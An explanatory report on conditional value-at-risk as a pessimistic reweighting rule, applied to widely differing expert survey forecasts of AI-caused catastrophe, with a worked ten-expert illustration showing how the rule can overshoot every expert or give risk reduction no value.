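# Conditional value-at-risk as a pessimistic reweighting of disputed AI catastrophe probabilities

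## How far experts disagree about AI catastrophe, and why the disagreement matters for decisions

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is a measure of risk from finance. It is the average loss over a set share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. Shifting as much probability as a fixed cap allows from good outcomes to bad ones, and then taking the ordinary average over all outcomes, gives the same number. CVaR is therefore a rule for how pessimistic to be. Such a rule would be useful to anyone who has to act on expert opinion about artificial intelligence, because experts put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe anywhere from almost zero to almost one.

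Suppose a government can impose a safety measure, such as a compulsory delay before developers release their most capable AI systems, and everybody agrees that it would halve the probability of a catastrophe. Each outcome is assigned a loss, a number for how bad it is. A catastrophe has a loss of 100, any other outcome has a loss of 0, and the measure adds 2 whatever happens. The expected loss of an option is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. An expert who puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% without the measure gets an expected loss of 1 without it and 2.5 with it (0.5 for the remaining risk and 2 for the measure itself), and advises against it. An expert who puts the probability at 20% gets 20 without the measure and 12 with it, and advises in favour. The two experts may agree on how bad each outcome is and on what the measure would do, and still give opposite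 advice because their probabilities differ.

In general, a measure that costs c and removes a fraction r of the probability p of a catastrophe with loss L pays for itself when r × p × L is greater than c. The break-even probability is therefore c/(rL), or 4% in the example. If every expert's estimate is on the same side of that point, their disagreement doesn't affect the choice. A reader commenting on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* made a similar point, arguing that policy should be very similar whether the chance of extinction is 2% or 17%. That is right for measures cheap enough to pay for themselves at 2%, but wrong for the measure in the example, which does so at 17% and not at 2%. The wider the forecasts spread, the more measures have a break-even probability that falls between them.

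### What the surveys found

The newest forecasts with a precise definition come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute uses to question AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. In the panel's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period by the end of it. The panel answered under a slow-progress scenario, in which AI does no more than assist human workers well, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it equals or beats the best humans at both mental and physical work.

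In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, and at 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid. The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which fits 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 figure rises about twelvefold. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (September 2026) quotes expert figures of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 that aren't tied to a scenario.

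A median doesn't show how widely a group's estimates vary. A median of 2% could come from a panel that nearly agrees or from one split between people at 0.01% and people at 50%. We have to look at other surveys for the spread, but they asked about other things.

In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and neighbouring fields gave their probability that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses power over its future before 2100. The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34.1%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%, with nine respondents at 70% or more. The respondents had come to a summit on existential risk, so they are not a representative sample of AI researchers. The highest answer was still 19 times the lowest, even though the group had largely agreed beforehand that the problem is serious.

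AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016. It published its latest round in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. One question concerned the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, with 1,489 answers, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania reports a lower quartile of 1%, meaning that about a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less, and highest answers of 100%. A Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers in October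 2026 had similar results. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave at least 10% to an AI catastrophe this century.

The previous AI Impacts round, from 2023, had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% on the same general question. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed those 1,321 answers and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority of very high answers pulls it up. Between the two rounds the median doubled while the mean rose by only about two percentage points, so whether the experts' estimate doubled depends on which summary is used. Who is asked matters at least as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports that when the event's organisers put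 nearly the same question to their audience, the median answer fell in the 40–60% band.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is older but has more careful definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it, and Hadshar's account, written with the institute, describes how 169 forecasters made forecasts, argued in teams and wrote down their reasons from June to October. They gave separate forecasts for catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and for extinction, defined to include any fall in the population below 5,000. The catastrophe question is similar enough to the LEAP one that their medians can be compared.

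| Median probability that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 (Hadshar) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI domain experts, 2022 (Hadshar) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, slow AI progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid AI progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

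The rows show that, on a single, tightly worded question, the typical member of one well-informed group can give a probability five or six times higher than the typical member of another. This is not evidence of a trend, because the respondents differ between rows and the 2026 experts answered under an assumption about progress.

The tournament's median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among domain experts. Individual answers were much further apart. An unofficial calculation from the tournament's results puts the 5th percentile at about 0.0001% and the 95th at 37%, a ratio of almost 400,000 to one. The calculation leaves out seven people who answered zero, so it overstates the 5th percentile.

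The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and domain experts because they disagreed about AI risk, and had them debate it. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 as 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptical group.

### Why answers about different catastrophes do not belong in one average

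Averaging these estimates is misleading because they refer to different outcomes. A researcher who gives 3% for extinction and another who gives 25% for "extinction or disempowerment" may hold identical views, but the average of their answers, 14%, is not an estimate of the probability of either outcome.

Neither the LEAP question nor the AI Impacts question covers every event that the other does, so no general formula converts answers to one into answers to the other. If someone used AI to help design a pandemic that killed a billion people, and humanity recovered, it would very probably count as an AI catastrophe in the LEAP question, but it would not count in the AI Impacts question. If AI systems permanently ran everything against human wishes while the population stayed as large as ever, that would count for AI Impacts but not for LEAP. Extinction is narrower than both and involves far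 greater losses, so someone who assigns it a loss of 100 has no reason to assign the same loss to the death of a tenth of humanity.

The wording of the question changes the answers as much as the choice of expert does. In the 2022 tournament, the domain experts' median for 2100 fell from 12% for catastrophe to 3% for extinction, and the superforecasters' median fell by a larger factor. When the adversarial collaboration's organisers asked about the death of more than 60% of humans within five years, the medians were higher than for the main question, at 32% among the concerned and 1% among the sceptics. When the threshold for harm is low enough, the disagreement about whether AI is dangerous almost disappears. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the LEAP experts who gave low probabilities of mass death by 2050 also gave a median of 62% for an AI-driven event that kills at least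 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the same year. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk, defines "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a better than 10% chance of reaching that level within five years.

Experts may interpret the same question differently. One of the safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 put the probability of extinction below 10% and saw disempowerment as most of the danger, but added that a disempowered humanity might not have a bad future. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it.

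Estimates are also hard to compare because they cover different periods and assume different conditions, especially when individuals give them in public. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at about 50% with no date attached, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at a reported 70% within three years if no regulation or coordinated slowdown comes first. The general AI Impacts question has no date either. Figures for the next three years, this century and all time cannot be compared until somebody converts them to a common date, which requires assumptions that the forecasters did not supply.

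The condition about regulation matters most for decisions. In the break-even formula, p is the probability of catastrophe if the government does not act. Many forecasts are instead conditional on whatever the forecaster expects governments to do. Some LEAP participants expected smaller disasters to bring protective rules into force before any catastrophe reached the 10% threshold. They gave low probabilities partly because they assumed somebody would take precautions, so citing those probabilities as proof that precautions are unnecessary would be circular.

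### Chance and ambiguity

Someone betting on a fair die does not know how it will land but does know that each face has a probability of one in six. With AI catastrophe, the probability itself is in doubt. Decision theorists use the term "ambiguity" for uncertainty about which probability is right.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, split the variation in the panel's forecasts across all questions into the uncertainty that individual experts expressed and the disagreement between them, and found that each made up roughly half. This result covers AI forecasting in general and may not hold for catastrophe, but it suggests that a decision maker who consults only one expert will miss a large part of the uncertainty, even if that expert is candid about their own.

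Some experts decline to give a probability. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and specialists about the risk of extinction, or a comparably grave and permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg answered 60–80%, that others thought the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and that a third group held that nobody knows enough to make an estimate. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, calling 10% "not unreasonable" and then adding that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan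 and Sayash Kapoor, argues against using such estimates in policy because no validated model or method supports them.

Language models' estimates vary much less than people's. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. But these estimates are probably not independent. 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like, and Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what humans have written, shaped by the companies' training choices. If so, the models' agreement cannot settle whether that average is the right thing to act on.

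However, a government that declines to estimate the probability must still decide whether to impose the safety measure, and either choice amounts to treating the probability as if it were above or below the break-even point. Ambiguity is a reason to choose carefully the rule for turning a spread of forecasts into a decision.

### A panel of ten forecasts, and two simple ways to act on it

Rules are easier to compare on a set of forecasts that share the same definitions. This example uses ten hypothetical experts who all estimate the probability of the same catastrophe by the same date, assuming nobody takes the protective measure under discussion. Their forecasts are 0.1%, 0.4%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 35% and 70%. These numbers are invented, and everything this report calculates from them is an illustration, not a survey finding. Their shape is realistic, though, with a mean of 14.65%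 and a median of 4%, close to the 16.2% and 5% in the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

The obvious response is to average. Give each expert a reference weight, here one tenth, multiply each forecast by its weight and add up the results. The sum is the pooled forecast:

p̄ = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₀p₁₀ = 14.65%

With a catastrophe loss of 100, the expected loss under the pooled forecast is 14.65. Averaging the ten experts' expected losses (0.1, 0.4, 1 and so on up to 70) also gives 14.65, because expected loss is proportional to the probability. The experts' disagreement therefore doesn't affect someone who minimises expected loss, who would make the same decision if all ten experts had said 14.65%.

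On this forecast, the measure from the opening example, which costs 2 and halves the risk, passes easily because it reduces expected loss from 14.65 to about 9.3. Five of the ten experts would still vote against it. A measure that also halves the risk but costs 12 fails because it would raise expected loss to about 19.3. The average depends heavily on the expert at 70%, who contributes 7 of the 14.65 points. The mean of the other nine is 8.5%.

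The cautious alternative is to adopt the most pessimistic forecast one judges credible and minimise expected loss as if it were true. Under this highest-forecast rule, the effective probability, meaning the probability used in the decision after any adjustment, is 70%. The measure costing 12 is then worth taking, with an expected loss of 47 against 70 for doing nothing. The government should be willing to pay up to 35 to halve the risk, compared with about 7.3 under the average. But the rule uses only one of the ten forecasts, so its result depends almost entirely on who counts as credible. Excluding the expert at 70% would lower the effective probability to 35%.

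Many possible AI policies fall between a ceiling of 7.3 and a ceiling of 35. A decision maker might reasonably feel that averaging gives too little weight to the chance that the pessimists are right, and that the highest-forecast rule gives no weight to anything else. CVaR has an adjustable number, the tail share α, which is the fraction of cases that count as the worst. At α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst case. CVaR may be a defensible rule between the average and the highest forecast, or just a technical way of choosing the number one already wanted. Which it is depends on whether the "cases" are outcomes or experts, and on whether anybody can give a reason for one α over another.

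## How conditional value-at-risk works as a worst-case reweighting

CVaR has two inputs, the tail share α and a reference distribution P, which lists the possible losses and their probabilities. Suppose a project has a 90% chance of no loss, an 8% chance of a loss of 10 and a 2% chance of a loss of 100. Its expected loss is 0.08 × 10 + 0.02 × 100 = 2.8. At a tail share of 5%, its CVaR is 46. The tail average and the capped reweighting both give this result.

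### The average of the worst cases

Value-at-risk, an older measure that banks use, is the smallest amount for which the chance of losing more is at most α. In the example, it is 10, because the chance of losing more than 10 is 2%, while the chance of losing more than 0 is 10%, which is over the 5% limit.

Value-at-risk does not depend on the size of any loss beyond it. If the worst loss in the example were 10,000 instead of 100, value-at-risk would still be 10. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, call this a very serious shortcoming. CVaR averages the losses in the tail, so it would rise from 46 to 4,006.

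The tail average covers the worst 5% of outcomes by probability, counting from the largest loss down. The loss of 100 has a probability of 2%, so it accounts for two of the five percentage points. The other three come from the loss of 10, which has a probability of 8%. The average is (2 × 100 + 3 × 10)/5 = 46.

Only part of the 8% counts, because Rockafellar and Uryasev's definition splits the block of probability at value-at-risk and uses just enough of it to fill the tail. CVaR is often described as the expected loss given that the loss is at least as bad as value-at-risk, which is correct when losses vary continuously but not when a single loss has a sizeable probability of its own. In the example, the average of all losses of 10 or more is 28, and the average of all losses above 10 is 100. Neither average covers the tail we asked for, since the first is over the worst 10% of the probability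 and the second is over the worst 2%.

*Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) illustrates the split with six equally likely scenarios and a tail share of 5/12. The tail holds two and a half scenarios, so CVaR puts a weight of 2/5 on each of the two worst losses and 1/5 on the third worst. Splitting a scenario matters for AI catastrophe because forecasters usually treat catastrophe as something that either happens or doesn't, which puts all the probability in two blocks.

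Splitting also stops CVaR from jumping when α changes slightly. If α falls from 2.1% to 1.9% in the example, value-at-risk rises from 10 to 100, but CVaR rises only from about 96 to 100. *A reverse ES (CVaR) optimization formula* (Guan, Jiao and Wang, 2022) defines CVaR as the average of value-at-risk over every tail share from zero up to α, which makes this smoothness easy to see. Value-at-risk is 100 for tail shares below 2% and 10 for those between 2% and 5%, so the average at α = 5% is again 46.

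CVaR has several names. Guan and colleagues call it expected shortfall, the term used in the Basel Accords, the international rules on bank capital. Many papers specify it by a confidence level instead of a tail share, so their "95% CVaR" is CVaR at α = 5%.

### The minimisation formula

Rockafellar and Uryasev also proved that CVaR is the solution to a small minimisation problem. Write X for the uncertain loss and E for an expected value under P. Then

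CVaR = the minimum over t of { t + (1/α) × E[max(0, X − t)] }

where t can be any number. One way to read the formula is to treat t as a reserve that somebody sets aside in advance. The reserve costs t whatever happens, and every unit of loss beyond it costs 1/α, or 20 in the example. With no reserve the total is 20 × 2.8 = 56. A reserve of 10 leaves only the loss of 100 uncovered, by 90, and the total is 10 + 20 × 0.02 × 90 = 46. A reserve of 100 covers everything and costs 100.

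The best reserve t is value-at-risk. Raising t by one unit costs 1 and saves 1/α times the probability that the loss exceeds t. The saving is larger than the cost as long as that probability is above α, which is true until t reaches value-at-risk. CVaR is the total cost at the best reserve.

The formula is mainly useful for computation. Someone choosing among many options can search over the options and t at the same time, without first working out the tail of each option. When losses are linear in the decision and P consists of a finite list of scenarios, this search becomes a linear programme, which computers solve quickly even at large scale, whereas value-at-risk has no comparable shortcut.

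### The worst reweighting

The second description of CVaR replaces P with a more pessimistic distribution Q and takes the ordinary expected loss under Q. The cap on reweighting limits how pessimistic Q can be. If P gives an outcome the probability pᵢ, then Q may give it at most pᵢ/α:

CVaR = the maximum of E_Q[X] over all distributions Q with qᵢ ≤ pᵢ/α for every outcome i

Mathematicians call this the dual representation. At a tail share of 5%, Q can make any outcome up to 20 times as likely as P does. Q must still be a probability distribution, so its probabilities can't be negative and must add up to 1.

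To find the worst permitted Q, we rank the outcomes from the highest loss to the lowest, then multiply each outcome's probability by 1/α, starting with the worst, until the new probabilities total 1. The outcome that would reach or exceed this total gets only the probability needed to bring it to exactly 1, and all better outcomes get zero.

| Loss | Probability under P | Most that Q can give it | Probability under the worst Q | Contribution to expected loss |
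|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 40% | 40% | 40 |
| 10 | 8% | 160% | 60% | 6 |
| 0 | 90% | 1,800% | 0% | 0 |

The contributions add up to an expected loss of 46. No other permitted Q gives a higher value, because the probability of the loss of 100 is already at its limit, and moving probability from the loss of 10 to no loss would lower the expected loss.

The worst Q gives the same result as the tail average because it is the tail, scaled up so that its probabilities sum to 1. The worst 5% consisted of two percentage points of probability at a loss of 100 and three at a loss of 10. Averaging over that 5% means dividing by 0.05, or multiplying by 20, which turns those probabilities into 40% and 60%.

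Ang, Sun and Yao, in *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures*, prove the result for losses in general by way of the minimisation formula. Take any permitted Q and any reserve t. Then

E_Q[X] = t + E_Q[X − t] ≤ t + E_Q[max(0, X − t)] ≤ t + (1/α) × E[max(0, X − t)]

The first inequality holds because replacing negative numbers with zero can't lower an average. The second holds because Q never makes an outcome more than 1/α times as likely as P does. So no permitted Q can produce an expected loss above the cost of any reserve. In the example, the Q in the table gives an expected loss of 46, and a reserve of 10 also costs 46, so 46 must be both the highest expected loss and the lowest cost. In general, the two are equal when t is value-at-risk and Q multiplies the probability of every loss above t by 1/α, gives no probability to losses below t, and assigns the remaining probability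 to a loss of exactly t.

The worst Q depends on the option being evaluated. Suppose a precaution reduces the loss of 100 to 5 and leaves the other two losses alone. The loss of 10 is now the worst outcome, and since its limit is 160%, the worst Q gives it all the probability. CVaR falls to 10. The event that used to cause a loss of 100 had a probability of 40% under the first worst Q and has zero under this one, although P gives it 2% in both cases. Somebody who minimises CVaR therefore judges each option by the reweighting that is worst for it, rather than judging them all by one pessimistic forecast.

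### From the average to the worst case

At α = 1 the cap is 1, so no probability can rise. None can fall either, because the total would then be less than 1. Q has to equal P, and CVaR is the ordinary expected loss. As α shrinks, the cap loosens and CVaR climbs:

| Tail share α | Cap on reweighting | CVaR in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 2 | 5.6 |
| 10% | 10 | 28 |
| 5% | 20 | 46 |
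| 3% | 33.3 | 70 |
| 2% | 50 | 100 |
| 1% | 100 | 100 |

Once α falls to the probability of the worst loss, that loss fills the entire tail. CVaR then equals the worst loss, and reducing α further doesn't change it.

"Worst case" here means the worst outcome with a nonzero probability under P. The cap on each outcome's weight is a multiple of its probability under P, so an outcome with zero probability always gets zero weight. If P wrongly omits a loss of 1,000, that loss will not affect CVaR, no matter how small α is.

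A small tail share also magnifies errors in P. Suppose the true chance of losing 100 is 1% instead of 2%, and the chance of no loss is 91%. Expected loss then falls from 2.8 to 1.8, while CVaR falls from 46 to 28. Sarykalin and colleagues, who mostly favour CVaR, warn that it can perform worse than value-at-risk on new data if the model of the tail is wrong. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, study the problem for losses that can occasionally be enormous. Their bound on the error in estimating CVaR from a sample contains the factor 1/α, which doubles when the tail share is halved. They also show that one extra observation can reverse which option looks best, even when one option is better by a clear margin. The probability of this is small, but more data can't remove it entirely. These results are about samples,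 and nobody has a sample of AI catastrophes, so an error in P is harder to detect in that case and the factor 1/α still magnifies it.

### The formula for a single catastrophe

The simplest case has one catastrophe with loss ℓ and probability p, and no loss otherwise. The worst Q gives the catastrophe as much probability as the cap allows, which is p/α, unless that is more than 1. Therefore

CVaR = ℓ × min(1, p/α)

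The minimisation formula gives the same answer. For any reserve t between 0 and ℓ, the quantity to minimise is t + (p/α) × (ℓ − t). This is a straight line in t, so its minimum is at one of the ends. It equals ℓ × p/α at t = 0 and ℓ at t = ℓ, and CVaR is the smaller of the two.

If a catastrophe has a loss of 100 and a probability of 2%, and the tail share is 5%, CVaR is 40 and the effective probability is 40%. If the catastrophe probability is 5% or more, the effective probability is 100%. This ceiling matters a lot when the catastrophe probability is a pooled forecast.

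The formula also helps resolve an inconsistency in the literature. Guan and colleagues describe CVaR as concave in the distribution of losses, which means that the CVaR of an average of two distributions is at least as high as the average of their two CVaRs. Mulumudi and colleagues describe it as convex in the loss distribution, which would imply the reverse. Guan and colleagues are right about averages of probabilities. Suppose two forecasts for the same catastrophe are 1% and 9%, again with a loss of 100 and a tail share of 5%. Their CVaRs are 20 and 100, which average 60. Averaging the forecasts first gives 5%, which has a CVaR of 100. CVaR is convex when the losses themselves are averaged, as when an investor puts half the money into each of two assets. Averaging a panel's forecasts before computing CVaR can therefore give a higher number than averaging the forecasts' individual CVaRs,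 but never a lower one.

### Coherent risk measures

Many other formulas turn a distribution of losses into one number. In the late 1990s Artzner and colleagues proposed conditions that a sensible one should meet, and called a measure "coherent" if it met them. Rockafellar (2018), in *Risk and Utility in the Duality Framework of Convex Analysis*, sets out the conditions for losses:

- The risk of two losses together is no greater than the sum of their separate risks.
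- Multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies the risk by that number.
- If one option's loss is never higher than another's, its risk is no higher.
- Adding a fixed amount to every loss adds that amount to the risk.

The last condition is convenient for policy because an intervention that adds 2 to the loss in every outcome adds exactly 2 to CVaR, just as it adds 2 to expected loss.

Value-at-risk fails the first condition. Suppose two independent hazards each have a 4% chance of a loss of 100, and the tail share is 5%. Each has a value-at-risk of zero, because its chance of loss is under 5%. But the chance that at least one causes a loss is 7.84%, so together they have a value-at-risk of 100. Someone using this measure could therefore hide a danger by splitting it into parts and assessing each one separately. CVaR is 80 for each hazard and 103.2 for the pair, which is below the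 sum of 160. Another popular measure, the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, fails the third condition because it can rate an option as riskier than another even though that option never has the higher loss. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that CVaR meets all the conditions, provided that it splits blocks of probability as described above. The two shorthand versions, which average the losses at or beyond value-at-risk or only those beyond it, are not coherent.

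For losses with finite variance, Ang and colleagues state a general theorem that follows from the conditions and a technical requirement about limits. Under this theorem, a risk measure is coherent if and only if it equals the highest expected loss over some set of probability distributions (more precisely, the least upper bound, since the set may have no single worst member). Each coherent measure has exactly one such set that is closed and convex, where "convex" means that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in it.

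CVaR, like other coherent risk measures, is a worst-case expectation over a set of distributions. The measures differ in which set they use. For ordinary expected loss, the set contains only P. For the worst case, it contains every distribution that gives zero probability to whatever P rules out. CVaR's set lies between these two and contains every distribution that stays under the cap.

The cap is the same multiple of P's probability for every outcome, and the only minimum is zero. Other coherent measures restrict Q differently. Ang and colleagues give one based on the mean and the size of above-average losses. Its set of allowed Qs limits the overall spread of the ratios between Q's probabilities and P's instead of limiting each ratio separately. Ang and colleagues also describe sets with a floor as well as a ceiling, so that Q can't reduce any outcome's probability to zero. If Q had to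 keep at least half of every probability in the example and could multiply none by more than 10.5, the highest expected loss would be 24.4, halfway between the mean of 2.8 and the CVaR of 46.

CVaR sets no floor on an outcome's weight, so good outcomes usually drop out of the calculation. Suppose the 90% chance of no loss became a 90% chance of a gain of 5. Expected loss would go from 2.8 to −1.7, a net gain, but CVaR would remain 46. This is a drawback when an activity has large benefits, as AI may. At a small tail share, CVaR does not count the benefits a precaution sacrifices, as long as the outcomes in which they occur stay outside the tail.

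When all N scenarios are equally likely, no scenario can have a weight above 1/(Nα), where α is the tail share. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2008) call the resulting set the "tail" uncertainty set in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, a survey of methods for making decisions that hold up across many possibilities. For ten scenarios and a tail share of 20%, the limit is one half, and the set consists of all the averages of two scenarios and every mixture of those averages. The worst member is the average of the two worst scenarios. At a tail share of 10%, a single scenario can take all the weight, and at 100% only the plain average of all ten remains.

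### What the set has to do with anybody's beliefs

P and α completely determine the set of distributions over which CVaR takes the worst case, so the set is not a collection of rival expert opinions. In the three-outcome example, it includes a distribution with a 40% chance of losing 100, even if no expert has suggested that figure, but excludes every distribution with a 50% chance of that loss, even if the best-informed expert believes one of them. If P is an average of expert forecasts, a panel that agrees on P and a panel whose widely differing forecasts average to P produce the same set.

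Rigter's (2022) thesis on automated decision-making, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, distinguishes robust methods from risk-sensitive ones. Robust methods start with a set of plausible models of the world and optimize for the worst of them, regardless of how likely each one is. Risk-sensitive methods start with one distribution over outcomes and give extra weight to the bad ones. CVaR is a risk-sensitive method. Its dual representation has the form of a robust method, but the "models" in its set come from reweighting P's probabilities, not from studying the world.

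Rockafellar allows that P may be only a nominal choice, possibly the product of "subjective guesswork", and regards ambiguity about probabilities as central to the theory of risk. A person who fully trusts P but cares especially about the worst 5% of outcomes will calculate the same CVaR for every option as a person who suspects that P understates some probabilities by a factor of up to 20. But this equivalence is not evidence that P is wrong by a factor of 20 rather than 3 or 300, nor does it establish that a rational person should prepare for the worst distribution in a set. As long as the cases being reweighted are outcomes, an expert can influence the result only by changing P or by persuading somebody to choose a different α.

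## What happens when outcomes are reweighted under one pooled forecast

The most direct way to apply CVaR to a panel of experts, called outcome reweighting, is to average their forecasts and then calculate the CVaR of the loss under that average. For a single catastrophe with pooled forecast p̄, the effective probability is p̄/α, capped at 100%. The figures below for the panel of ten experts are illustrative calculations, and a catastrophe again has a loss of 100.

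### Agreement and disagreement give the same answer

Suppose two experts both put the probability of catastrophe at 10%. At α = 25%, the effective probability is 10%/25% = 40%. If instead one says 0% and the other says 20%, the pooled forecast is still 10%, so the effective probability is again 40%. In the second case the experts disagree about whether there is any danger at all, but a government using this rule would pay the same for a given precaution in both cases.

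The same holds for losses of any kind. In the minimisation formula for CVaR, the experts' views enter only through the expected loss beyond the reserve t, and for every t

E_P̄[max(0, X − t)] = w₁E₁[max(0, X − t)] + … + wₙEₙ[max(0, X − t)]

where P̄ is the pooled distribution, wᵢ is the reference weight of expert i and Eᵢ is the expected value under that expert's distribution. If two panels have the same P̄, they have the same left-hand side for every t, and therefore the same CVaR. As *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) notes, CVaR depends on nothing except the distribution of the loss.

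Risk theorists call a measure law-invariant if it rates any two losses with the same distribution as equally risky. *Partial Law Invariance and Risk Measures* (Shen, Van Oosten and Wang, 2024) explains why this can be undesirable. An insurer may have enough data on ordinary property claims to be confident of their distribution, but very little data on a recently listed stock. If its model happens to assign both the same distribution, a law-invariant measure rates them as equally risky, although the insurer has much less reason to trust the model for the stock. Likewise, outcome reweighting treats a 10% chance of AI catastrophe, averaged from conflicting guesses, exactly like a lottery with a known 10% chance of the same loss.

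Disagreement can still affect CVaR by changing the pooled distribution, if the danger arises more than once. Suppose a country deploys two AI systems, each expert's forecast applies independently to each system, and each catastrophe causes a loss of 100. If both experts say 10%, the chance of two catastrophes is 1% and the chance of exactly one is 18%. If one expert says 0% and the other 20%, the averaged chances are 2% and 16%, because an expert who is right about one system is also right about the other. The disagreement raises CVaR at α = 5% from 120 to 140. Rigter relies on a similar mechanism in proposing CVaR for an automated decision maker that has a belief distribution over possible models of its environment, so that one measure covers both chance and lack of knowledge.

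This doesn't help with a catastrophe that can happen only once, such as extinction. The rule then depends on the chance that the catastrophe happens at all, which is 19% if the experts agree and 18% if they disagree. At α = 25%, disagreement lowers the effective probability from 76% to 72%, making the rule slightly less cautious.

In the earlier example of forecasts of 1% and 9%, the pooled CVaR was 100, while the experts' separate CVaRs averaged 60. *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty* (2021) attributes this kind of gap to ambiguity and calls the property ambiguity sensitivity. This property doesn't answer the complaint, because two experts who agreed on 5% would also produce a pooled CVaR of 100. Disagreement creates the gap by lowering the average of the separate figures, so a government that uses only the pooled figure never sees it.

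### More pessimistic than every expert

The panel of ten has a pooled forecast of 14.65%, and its highest individual forecast is 70%. At a tail share of α = 20%, the effective probability is 14.65%/20% = 73.25%, which is higher than any expert's estimate. The same is true at every tail share below 14.65%/70%, or about 20.9%.

Minimising CVaR under the pooled forecast can lead the government to adopt a measure that all ten experts would reject if they minimised expected loss. Suppose a measure costs 36 and halves the risk. CVaR at α = 20% is 73.25 without the measure and about 72.6 with it, so the government should adopt it. The most pessimistic expert, who puts the risk at 70%, gets an expected loss of 70 without the measure and 71 with it, and so would reject it. The government would also reject it under the highest-forecast rule. The other nine experts put the risk lower, so they would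 find the measure even less worthwhile.

The overshoot gets worse when the experts agree. If all ten had forecast 14.65%, every tail share below 100% would give an effective probability above every expert's forecast. Someone who wants extra caution because the experts disagree would want the adjustment to shrink as their forecasts converge, but with one pooled forecast it stays the same size.

### When reducing the risk has no value

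The effective probability is 100% whenever p̄ is at or above α. At α = 10%, a measure that cuts the pooled risk from 14.65% to 11% leaves CVaR at 100, so it has no value under CVaR. If the measure costs anything, adopting it raises CVaR, and the rule excludes it. Under the plain average, the same cut is worth 3.65.

A smaller tail share is supposed to make decisions more cautious. For the panel of ten, this table shows how much a government should be willing to pay to halve the risk, from 14.65% to 7.325%:

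| Tail share α | Effective probability before | Effective probability after | Most worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14.65% | 7.33% | 7.33 |
| 50% | 29.3% | 14.65% | 14.65 |
| 20% | 73.25% | 36.63% | 36.63 |
| 14.65% | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| 10% | 100% | 73.25% | 26.75 |
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

As α falls from 100%, the most a government following the rule would spend to reduce the risk rises until α equals the pooled forecast, then falls to zero. At α = 5%, the government would reject even the measure from the opening example, which halves the risk at a cost of 2 and easily passes on the plain average (α = 100%). A government that chose 5% because it was very worried about AI would therefore do less to reduce the risk than one that chose 100%.

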